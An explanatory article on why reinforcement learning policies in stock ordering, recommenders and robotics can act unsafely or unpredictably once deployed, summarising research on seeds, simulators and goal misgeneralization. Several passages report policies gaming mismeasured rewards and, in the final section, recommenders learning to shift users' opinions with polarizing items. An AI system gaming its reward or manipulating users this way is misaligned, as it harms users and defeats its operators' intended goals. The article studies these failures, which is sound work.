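# Safety and predictability risks of deploying reinforcement learning in recommender systems, transportation, supply chains and robotics

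## What is a reinforcement learning policy, and when is its behavior illogical or unsafe?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision rule, called a policy, by trial and error. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and over many decisions it adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Learned policies now pick videos, match drivers to passengers, order stock for warehouses and move robots' joints. In most of these jobs the policy replaces something that already worked (the incumbent), whether an older algorithm, a hand-written rule or a person. A policy with an excellent average score may still do something dangerous, foolish or unexpected, so the average alone does not show whether replacing the incumbent is wise.

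### A shop that orders stock

A shop manager decides every Monday how many units of one product to order. The *state* is what the manager knows on Monday, such as that 30 units are on the shelf, 20 more will arrive next week, and a holiday is coming up. The *action* is the size of the order. The *reward* comes at the end of the week. Inventory theory usually scores a period by a loss. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which describes the ordering system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, defines this loss as $b$ for every unit that customers wanted and could not buy, plus $h$ for every unit left over. The reward is the negative of this loss. If $b=4$, $h=1$ and the shop has 30 units to sell, a week in which customers want 35 units earns −20, and a week in which they want 22 earns −8.

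Even this simple reward requires judgment, because a customer who finds an empty shelf leaves no record, so firms struggle to estimate $b$. Xie and colleagues report that Alibaba scores its orders by how often products run out and how long units sit in stock.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over several actions. In a supply chain, this week's order changes next month's stock, so a single week's reward is a poor measure of a policy. RL instead maximizes the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$ per week, a loss ten weeks away counts for about 35 percent of the same loss today. The policy is then optimized over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten, weeks, which Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the effective horizon in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*.

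The standard formal model is the Markov decision process $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma \rangle$: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the shop got there. The aim is to find the policy that maximizes

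$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Many algorithms get there by way of a *value function*,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big],$$

the return to expect from ordering $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. (The version $V^{\pi}(s)$ leaves the first order to $\pi$ as well.) A neural network usually holds an estimate of $Q$, and the program picks the order with the highest estimate. If the estimate for some huge order happens to be too high, the shop gets a huge order.

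### Learning live, in a simulator or from logs

The most direct way to gather experience is online, on the real system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a Chinese budget hotel chain that did this at five Shanghai hotels in 2015. The policy set an average room discount and learned from bookings as they came in. With probability 0.1, it tried a random discount, which the designers kept within one step of the best discount known so far. This caution was warranted because a real system offers no separate place to practice, so the policy has to perform tolerably and safely while it is still learning (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*).

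An agent can make mistakes in a simulator without real consequences. Gazi and colleagues cite the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo, which its developers trained entirely in simulation and then stopped updating. The races against the champions also took place in the game, so the physics were the same in training and in use, whereas an agent trained in a simulator and then deployed in a warehouse or on a street meets different physics.

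Offline RL uses only recorded data. According to Rawat, Facebook's Horizon platform trained the first version of a policy for sending or dropping phone notifications entirely on records from the system the policy was meant to replace. The rule that produced such records is called the *logging policy*, written $\mu$. Combining recorded data with simulation is also common. For example, Xie and colleagues run past customer demand through a simple simulated warehouse, which is sound as long as the shop's orders would not have changed what customers wanted.

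Logs describe what happened under the old policy, and the question is usually about the new one. The basic tool for crossing that gap is the *importance ratio*,

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)},$$

the new policy's probability of an action divided by the logging policy's. Suppose that, in one particular state, the old rule ordered 20 units with probability 0.8 and 40 units with probability 0.2, and that the average rewards were −14 and −6. A new policy would order 40 units with probability 0.6. Each logged week with an order of 40 then gets a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$ and each week with an order of 20 a weight of $0.4/0.8=0.5$. The weighted average is −9.2, against −12.4 under the old rule, and the shop has learned this without placing a single new order.

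Reweighting has two limits. If the old rule never ordered 60 units, the ratio for that order has a zero in the denominator, and reweighting cannot supply an outcome that nobody observed. The ratios also multiply over time, so ten consecutive weeks with a weight of 3 give that stretch of the log a weight of 59,049, and a few lucky or unlucky stretches can determine the estimate.

### Unsafe, illogical, unpredictable

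An action is **unsafe** if it causes harm or breaks a limit. What counts as harm depends on the job. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the examples of a robot that hurts a person and a recommender that spreads false or racially discriminating information. It also cites a much wider definition, under which agents are safe if they "act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". The narrower sense is more useful because the wider one would make every bad stock order a safety failure. Limits are easier to define than harms. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give each limit its own running total and ceiling, and propose counting violations of each separately so that a high return cannot hide them.

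An action is **illogical** if a competent operator can see that another available action is better. A surprising action can still be logical, such as a very large order placed because a promotion starts on Friday. Xie and colleagues complain that standard RL methods in inventory work produce orders that are hard to interpret, and that learning can suffer from "obvious blunders", such as large orders when stock is already high. The blunders are illogical, but being hard to interpret does not make an order illogical.

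A policy is **unpredictable** if small changes in input, or retraining, change its behavior in ways nobody can anticipate. This differs from randomness. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) measures predictability by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty that each further step adds over an endless run. This measure suits a robot whose next move a bystander has to guess. But it would rate a shop's ordering policy as less predictable for choosing at random between two sensible orders, even though the manager knows the exact odds. It would also rate a deterministic policy as fully predictable even if a tiny change in its starting point made it behave very differently.

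Each fault can occur without the other two:

- *Unsafe only.* In the simulations of *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a news recommender learned to shift users' opinions with polarizing items. Retraining led back to much the same policy each time, so the behavior was predictable. It also collected plenty of reward, and an operator looking at the engagement figures would have had no blunder to point to.
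- *Illogical only.* A shop's policy orders another 200 units whenever the storeroom is full. It does so every time, nobody gets hurt, and the storeroom has space to spare. The shop merely loses money.
- *Unpredictable only.* Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the algorithm Dreamer V3 to balance a simulated pole on a cart. From almost identical starting points the cart and pole followed quite different paths, yet all of them stayed within a region that earns high reward.

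In practice these faults can overlap, and an unpredictable policy can become an unsafe one. The same two researchers started a simulated two-legged walker several times with torso angles that differed by about 0.0005 degrees. After 50 steps the runs had diverged, and their total rewards differed markedly, although neither the simulator nor the policy contained any randomness. Their later paper, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), measured how fast such gaps grow, using the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths separate. For a humanoid trained to walk with a standard algorithm, the exponent was about 0.19 per step. At that rate a small gap doubles every three or four steps and grows ten-thousandfold in about 48. Sometimes the humanoid fell over as a result. Further training with a reward for staying close to a good reference run cut the exponent to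 0.0034, a doubling time of some 200 steps, so the sensitivity is not inherent to the walking task. All these results come from simulation, with three training runs per setting.

Retraining is the other source of unexpected behavior, and it may be the more awkward one for a company. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) report that policies from separate runs of the same algorithm can earn similar returns but behave and fail differently. They conclude that this makes safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement after a fix may be an accident of the run. A safety test of one policy therefore provides little evidence about the retrained version. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some causes of this variation, including network design, tuning settings, hardware and delays in real-time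 systems.

A policy can change quickly during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in a typical system learning Atari games, a handful of updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states. They suspect that this helps learning because it makes the program try more things. It is a drawback when the policy is deployed, because its actions can then depend on which update happened to come last.

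Two policies can behave identically and still differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used imitation learning, which involves no trial and error, to train several neural networks on one fixed set of expert choices, changing only the random seed. Some of the policies chose the same action in every state they could reach, yet relied on different features of the input. These differences mattered once the environment changed, when a combination of such policies held up better than single ones. Variation between runs can be reduced, however, and the method of Hussing and colleagues cut it by up to two orders of magnitude across 18 simulated control tasks while keeping performance competitive.

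### What counts as evidence, and how much there is

The early statement of the whole problem is the 2019 list by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who named nine obstacles between RL research and real use:

1. learning from fixed logs
2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. very large sets of states and actions
4. safety limits
5. states that sensors show only in part, or that drift
6. rewards that are vague or pull in several directions
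7. operators who want explanations
8. decisions due in real time
9. long delays in sensors, machinery or rewards

The list includes safety, and the demand for explanations relates to illogical behavior. The list has no separate entry for consistency between training runs.

The evidence about these obstacles varies widely in strength. A proof is certain only under its stated assumptions. Hussing and colleagues, for example, prove that two runs will produce similar policies if both add randomness in proportion to the disagreement between their value estimates. In practice, neither run has access to the other's estimates, so the researchers' working method uses a substitute, and the proof does not cover that method.

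Simulation can produce a failure on demand and isolate its cause. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) added real-world obstacles to simulated control tasks, first singly and then combined. Two of the best algorithms at the time failed quickly when the obstacles were combined, even when each was mild. This establishes a weakness in those algorithms, but simulation cannot show how often a real machine would meet such a combination.

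By replaying logs with importance ratios or a learned value function, developers can estimate how a new policy would have performed with real customers without putting them at risk. These estimates apply only to situations and actions that the logs cover.

A randomized field test gives the best evidence on average effects. Rawat reports two week-long tests of a learned advertising bidder at Meta, each over about 50 billion ad impressions, with gains of 0.17 and 0.16 percent. Tests that large can detect tiny changes in what the company measures, but they can't detect harms it doesn't measure, and the average can hide a rare disaster. When companies can't treat two customers differently at the same moment, they switch the whole market between policies every few hours or days (a switchback test). Or they compare the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group (difference-in-differences),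 which is weaker evidence because the two groups may already have been on different trends.

An incident report shows that something went wrong outside the laboratory, but it often doesn't establish whether a learned policy was at fault. It also doesn't include the number of days without an incident.

Field evidence is scarce. Rawat surveyed applications outside game engines, language models and robotics, and found that they are rare and that few are adequately documented. Many papers that advertise "real-world" results report only tests in a simulator or on replayed old data. His table of confirmed deployments, which does include language-model training, lists eleven systems in nine domains. These domains include recommendation, ride-hailing dispatch and inventory, but the table lists no road vehicles or traffic signals. In two of the domains, chip layout and language-model training, RL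 is used only before the product ships. Almost all the systems belong to a few very large technology companies, which typically give the policy one narrow decision within a larger system.

Reinforcement learning policies show measured gains of a fraction of a percent to a few percent when compared with the systems already in live use, while studies in simulators or on old data report gains from tens of percent to more than a hundred percent. Most of the accounts also come from the companies that run the systems, which have little reason to write up policies they quietly switched off.

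## Why can a policy that did well in training act badly in use?

A training score measures performance on one reward, with one body of data or one simulator, in one run of the learning program. Any of these can differ from what matters in use. It helps to separate seven general causes because they need different remedies, though they often act together and some make others worse.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

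Reward misspecification occurs when the reward measured in training differs from the one the designers intended. The measured reward is $\hat r = r + e$, where $r$ is the intended reward and $e$ is the measurement error. The learning algorithm receives only $\hat r$, which it can raise by raising $r$ or by reaching situations in which $e$ is large. Nothing in training favors raising $r$, and a stronger algorithm searches more thoroughly for both ways to raise $\hat r$.

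The shop in the previous section has a cost of 1 per unsold unit and 4 per missed sale. If the firm computes the reward from its sales records, which don't include missed sales, the measured shortage cost is always zero. A policy that never orders anything then earns the maximum measured reward of 0 every week, even though its intended reward is −120 in a week when customers want 30 units. A sensible policy that stocks 30 units in a week when customers want 22 earns −8, so it scores worse than never ordering. More data and a larger network would only make training reach the never-order policy sooner.

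A manager would notice some badly chosen reward measures within days. The problem is harder to notice when a measure tracks the goal in every situation the designers tried but not in others. A recommender rewarded for engagement can score higher by changing what its users want, and a simulated traffic controller rewarded for average speed can score higher by blocking an on-ramp.

### Situations the old data do not describe

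A policy's actions help to produce the states it faces next, whereas an image classifier has no influence on which photograph comes next. Replacing an old rule with a new policy therefore leads to situations that the old rule never produced, even if nothing else in the world changes. Suppose a shop's old rule kept between 10 and 60 units on the shelf. A new policy orders a little more each week, and after two months the shelf holds 140. The logs contain no case with 140 units, so the next order is based on a guess, and a bad guess can take the shop further from anything on record.

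Small disagreements are enough. Let the action probabilities of the two policies differ by at most a share $\delta$ in every state. After $t$ decisions, the probabilities of the states they reach still overlap by at least

$$(1-\delta)^t.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees an overlap of at least about 60 percent after 10 decisions, 36 percent after 20 and 8 percent after 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for the real world and an imperfect model of it, and the same algebra covers two policies in one world. The true overlap can be much higher than this minimum. For example, a bakery that throws out its unsold bread every evening starts each morning in much the same state whatever it baked the day before, so its errors have little chance to accumulate. Distribution shift is worst where actions have lasting effects,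 such as on stock, traffic queues and users' habits.

Even a policy trained without faults can also become outdated because the world changes. Gazi and colleagues observe that deep RL has tended to succeed where the important variables and dynamics barely change between training and use. They contrast this with phone apps that decide when to send people health advice. Each new group of users differs from the last, and within a few years new technology changes both the variables and the relationships between them.

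### Picking the action with the highest estimate

Suppose a shop can choose among 100 actions, each truly worth 10. A value function estimates each of them with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average. The policy, however, takes the action with the highest estimate, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations. The chosen action therefore looks worth about

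$$10 + 2 \times 2.5 = 15.$$

With 10 actions, the highest estimate would average about 13.1, and with 1,000 about 16.5, so the overestimate grows with the number of actions. *Conservative DDPG* (2024) attributes overestimation in value learning to the general rule that, on average, the highest noisy estimate is at least as high as the highest true value.

In this example, every action is equally good, so only the forecast is wrong. The policy can also choose badly when some estimates have larger errors than others. Suppose 10 actions are common in the log, each with a true value of 10 and a typical estimation error of 0.5, while 90 actions never appear in it, each with a true value of 5 and a typical error of 4. The highest estimate will be about 10.8 among the common actions and about 14.9 among the absent ones. The policy will therefore almost always choose an absent action and get 5 instead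 of 10. The cause is extrapolation error, which leads the policy to favor the actions with the least data.

The error also spreads from one estimate to another. Value learning sets the estimate for today's action to today's reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate for tomorrow. If tomorrow's best action is overestimated by 5, today's estimate inherits 4.5 of that error at $\gamma = 0.9$, and choosing the highest estimate today adds another overestimate. If, for simplicity, every update adds an overestimate of 5, the inherited error $x$ satisfies $x = 0.9(x+5)$ and settles at 45.

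Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, ran the standard controlled experiment. They used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and an algorithm called DDPG, which trains one neural network to estimate values and another to choose actions that the first rates highly. A DDPG agent that could not act had to learn from one of three sets of recorded data:

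- everything another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety
- the growing record of a second DDPG agent that was acting and learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on the same data
- a million steps recorded from an already trained expert

In all three cases, the agent that could not act did significantly worse than the one that had produced the data. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. With the expert's data, the agent soon took actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged from the returns it earned. An agent limited to logged data cannot correct such mistakes as an acting agent would, by trying the overrated action and recording the disappointing result. When Fujimoto and colleagues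 restricted the choice to actions resembling those in the data, in every task the resulting policy matched or beat the one that had produced the data.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on Atari games, where the offline algorithms of the time performed worse than the policy that had generated their data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that the usual stabilizers, including very large datasets, reduce the overestimation only slightly. Offline algorithms now usually include a specific safeguard, such as the deliberately low value estimates in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

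A small 2026 experiment by Hussing and colleagues shows that a slight change in one setting can lead a policy to act on value estimates that are far too high. The problem had one state, actions between −5 and 5, and two reward peaks, at −2 and 2. The training data covered only actions between −3 and 0. The researchers varied the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly the algorithm rewards the policy for staying random. At 0.1, the value estimates outside the data were already too high, but the policy settled on the peak at −2 and never tried the actions they applied to. At 0.15, the policy at first spread over the whole range and tried those actions. It then drifted toward higher actions, where the estimates rose without limit but the reward did not. The researchers designed the problem to produce this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs, but it does show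 that a policy can behave well for a long time while its value function is badly wrong.

### A simulator that is slightly wrong

A simulator supplies unlimited experience of a world that does not quite exist. The *simulation lemma* limits how far this can mislead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. Take a simulator whose rewards are correct and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of probability that it places on the wrong next states, over all states and actions (the total variation distance). For any fixed policy $\pi$ and any starting state $s$,

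$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Both factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ have a plain meaning. No state can be worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability in one step costs at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount, discounted by $\gamma$. The simulator can make the same mistake at every later step, which contributes the other factor. (Many papers, among them *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), measure the error by the sum of absolute differences in probability. That number is twice as large, so their version has a 2 in the denominator.)

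For $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 1 \times 0.01}{0.01^2} = 99,$$

while the largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A simulator that is 99 percent right at every step thus comes with almost no guarantee. The long horizon is to blame. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same simulator has a bound of 0.9 against a largest possible return of 10. Errors in the reward matter much less, because they enter with only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A reward error of 0.01 per step costs at most 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

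The figure of 99 is also too pessimistic as a worst case. The usual proof counts another 1 percent of the probability as misplaced at every step, so beyond 100 steps the total exceeds 100 percent, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the simulated and real probabilities, which shrinks toward zero but can't go below it. Their exact worst case for the same numbers is 49.7.

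Their two-state example of that worst case can be pictured as a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs. In the simulator it runs forever and earns 100. In reality it has a 1 percent chance at each step of breaking down for good, and it earns 50.3. If a mechanic repairs every breakdown within one step, the simulator's error is still 1 percent, but the real machine earns 99.0, and the loss falls from about 50 to about 1. Because the bound depends only on $\varepsilon$, it has to cover the machine that nobody can repair. It cannot reflect that in many systems mistakes are temporary, or point in different directions and partly cancel. Rawat gives a numerical example for a different worst-case bound, on the loss from acting greedily with an inaccurate value function. In a small engine-replacement problem, that bound allowed a loss of 72.1, and the actual loss was 2.3.

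Developers still can't safely assume a typical error, because the lemma concerns one fixed policy and they search the simulator for the best one. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error for a single policy. The search also favors policies whose performance the simulator overestimates, for the same reason that the best of 100 noisy estimates looks like 15. For example, a simulator that leaves out an unrepairable breakdown can make a reckless policy look good.

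*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's error in each period into two parts. *Response error* is the wrong outcome for a given situation, such as too many simulated sales for the stock on the shelf. *State-displacement error* comes from having drifted into the wrong situation, such as a simulated shelf with 40 units when the real one has 15. Better sales data can reduce response error directly, but state-displacement error carries forward mistakes from earlier steps. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for simulators fitted to logs. In this version, the total error depends on the simulator's average error on the logged data and on the distance between the new policy and the one that produced the logs. A simulator can therefore pass every test on old data and still be inaccurate in the situations the new policy reaches.

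### The same recipe, a different policy

Retraining can change how a policy behaves because training a neural network involves chance. The random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training data and the actions the policy tries while exploring.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how much the random seed alone can change results. They trained a standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, and changed only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and a statistical test, averaged over the course of training, gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. Ten runs can be split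 into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a gap is possible but not how often it occurs. The result was still a serious warning at the time because every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out.

Settings that seem minor had even larger effects. On the same running task, the algorithm PPO scored an average of 2,201 with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. A developer who rewrites the training code or enlarges the network may therefore get a very different policy.

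Recent work has confirmed this sensitivity to the random seed and also found limits to it. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, reports five runs of a hovering task with the same seed and five with different seeds. The same-seed runs produced networks with identical parameters. The others scored 18.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7 percent of the mean. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, which helps in finding faults, but it only hides the variation between seeds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating a single lucky seed as evidence.

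Variation in behavior is harder to tolerate than variation in scores. Hussing and colleagues trained three policies for a simulated cheetah with a good modern algorithm and started them from the same state. All three succeeded, but one began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the study's conclusion depended on the seed. Three RL runs with the same objective gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for one effect of training on behavior, so a researcher with a single run could have reported either a positive or a negative effect.

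Such differences can determine whether a policy works on a real robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that learned in simulation to insert a peg in a hole. With some random seeds, the policies learned to drop the peg above the hole and catch it again at a better angle. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on hardware because it needed precise timing. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added random noise to their actions in the simulator, and kept the one that performed best. The ranking under noise agreed well with performance on the real robot.

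Tests on real robots add further variation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested policies on a low-cost robot arm, ten attempts at a time. These policies had learned by imitating people, without any reward, so the result bears on neural-network training in general. With 100 demonstrations, the policy trained from one random seed succeeded 6 times out of 10, while the policy from another seed never did, even when the researchers repeated the test. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had failed produced a policy that scored 7, and the other seed's policy scored 3. Six days later, the policy that had scored 7 scored 2, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether a low score is due to the policy or to the day of the test.

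The severity of the problem varies. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured variation between seeds when offline RL algorithms learned to reach goals in simulated mazes and object-handling tasks. It describes the variance as small, averaging 0.0025 to 0.0043 by task. This corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly five to seven percentage points in the success rate, which is too small to overturn a comparison between very different methods. It could still matter to a company deciding whether to replace its current policy with one that is two points better.

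### Trying actions whose results are unknown

A policy that learns in use has to try actions whose results are unknown, because it can't otherwise discover better ones. This is called exploration, and it can cause harm even when the system works as designed. For example, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and picks a random action one time in ten makes 1,000 random choices a day. If one in 500 of these causes harm, the system causes harm twice a day on average.

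Rawat cites a classic theorem showing that some loss is unavoidable when a method repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Any method that does well on all such problems gets less reward than always choosing the best action would, and the gap grows at least logarithmically with the number of decisions. The way a policy explores can make the loss far greater. Purely random exploration may need exponentially more trials as the horizon grows. If success takes the right choice between two options 20 times in a row and the reward comes only at the end, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Methods that favor actions with uncertain but possibly high values can reduce the growth in trials to polynomial.

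A policy that learns from people can run only a few trials. Gazi and colleagues list the dangers of harming users, burdening them and driving them away, and the policy can learn nothing more from a person who deletes the app. This makes extrapolation error harder to correct. An online policy corrects an overrated action by taking it, but the customer or patient suffers the bad result. An offline policy spares them this but leaves the error in place until deployment, when the policy may take the action repeatedly. Developers can switch exploration off before release so that the policy stops trying random actions, but it also stops learning and may perform badly when conditions change.

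### A goal that matched only in training

A policy can be trained on the right reward and act skillfully, yet still pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. A policy's "goal" here means the reward that its behavior would best fit. Suppose the shop's promotions always fell in December during the training years. A policy that stocks up for promotions and one that stocks up for December earn the same reward on that data. If the shop then moves its promotion to May, the December policy still orders skillfully for December, so it fills the storeroom in winter and runs out in spring.

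Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the trained agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

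Two further tests narrowed down what the agent had learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so it was not heading for the wall. The part of the program that estimates value gave about the same number whether or not the screen showed a coin. In a separate maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 cases. Either choice was consistent with its training, which had never separated color from shape.

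Replications support the finding. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because a player who runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent's score is therefore little evidence that it was seeking the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to collect the coin wherever it lay if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues had seen great improvement when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

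The 2 percent figure does not hold in every environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels that separated the true goal from its stand-in, from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With ordinary training, the policies misgeneralized until that share reached about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third.

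They also prove that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal when the levels that distinguish it from the right goal are rare. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the two goals. Failing completely on those levels lowers a policy's average return by at most $\alpha$. If training stops within some margin of the best possible average return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than that margin, the final policy can have a high average return and still have the wrong goal.

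One remedy is to concentrate training on the levels where the policy's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. In theory this removes the problem for every mix of levels the designers can generate. In the experiments it usually helped. In one game, every version of the method succeeded when 1 percent of the training levels were separating levels, while ordinary training needed 10 percent. The method failed when separating levels were too rare for the program to find. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the achievable return was wrong. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the rare levels, so the first cause can still lead to failure. All these experiments used games. They show that a competent policy can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

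### Telling the causes apart

When a policy fails, the most informative first step is to recompute the reward for the failed episode. Langosco and colleagues use this reward to distinguish reward misspecification, where the policy behaves badly but scores well, from goal misgeneralization, where it scores badly on the same reward function it was trained on. The remaining checks in the table follow from the mechanisms above and need no established protocol.

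| Cause | What to check | Sign that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | The reward for the failed episode | High reward, bad outcome |
| Distribution shift | Similar situations in the training data | Few or none |
| Extrapolation error | The value estimate against the return that followed, and the action's frequency in the log | Estimate far too high, action rare |
| Simulator error | The simulator's response to the recorded real states and actions | Its next states differ from the real ones |
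| Seeds and settings | Several new training runs | Only some of them fail |
| Exploration | Whether the program picked the action as an experiment | It did, and the failure stops with exploration off |
| Goal misgeneralization | New test cases that separate the goal from whatever accompanied it in training | The policy skillfully follows the companion |

The last row needs the word "skillfully", because a policy that merely gets lost in a new situation also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues compared whether a path through a small grid was better explained by a policy heading for some goal or by one following a fixed rule without a goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the policy was goal-directed for a path to the wrong square, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so in practice someone has to judge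 by eye whether the policy is acting skillfully.

Several rows can apply at once. A shop's order for 600 units may come from a stock level that was missing from the log, an inflated estimate for large orders, and a seed that inflated that estimate more than others would have. A sign that matches a row therefore only suggests a cause. Developers can test the suspected cause by removing it and changing nothing else. Langosco and colleagues did this by scattering a few coins, and Hussing and colleagues by changing one coefficient. Developers need to run several seeds before and after the change to rule out luck.

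The checks also require records of the rewards, the probability of each action, the value estimates, and the exact version of the policy that was running. The company that operates the system can keep all of these, but an outside investigator with only an accident report can carry out almost none of the checks.

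## Do recommenders trained by reinforcement learning manipulate or harm their users?

A recommender chooses what a person sees next from a collection too large to browse in full. Designers who treat this as an RL problem usually take the user's recent clicks and viewing as the state, an item or a page of items as the action, and a click or a minute of viewing as the reward. The user is then the environment, and the recommender can increase its reward either by learning what the user likes or by turning the user into someone who clicks more.

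In simulations, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (RL) have learned to manipulate users when designers gave the simulated users tastes that the recommender could change to increase its reward. In live tests at YouTube and at two Chinese companies, Kuaishou and JD, RL raised engagement and sometimes produced faulty output. The published results concern clicks, viewing and purchases, so they don't show whether users' preferences changed.

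### The "user tampering" argument

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans argue from a causal diagram. They imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because he has friends in the cover photos. A recommender that records only clicks has the same state for both, yet Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a variable, $\theta_t$, for interests that the system does not observe. Recommendations can change these interests, which in turn affect how the user responds to the next item.

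A recommendation $A_t$ can then affect the reward $R$ by two routes, where $S$ is the recorded state:

$$A_t \rightarrow S_{t+1} \rightarrow R_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}.$$

In the intended route, on the left, the user receives an item and clicks on it, and the recommender receives a reward. In the route on the right, the item changes the user's interests, which makes a click on the next item more likely.

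Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if a recommender can raise its expected reward by the right-hand route in the diagram. A policy *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not change users' interests. Because exploitation is a property of a trained policy, while learnability is a property of the problem, the diagram alone cannot show that a deployed recommender manipulates anyone.

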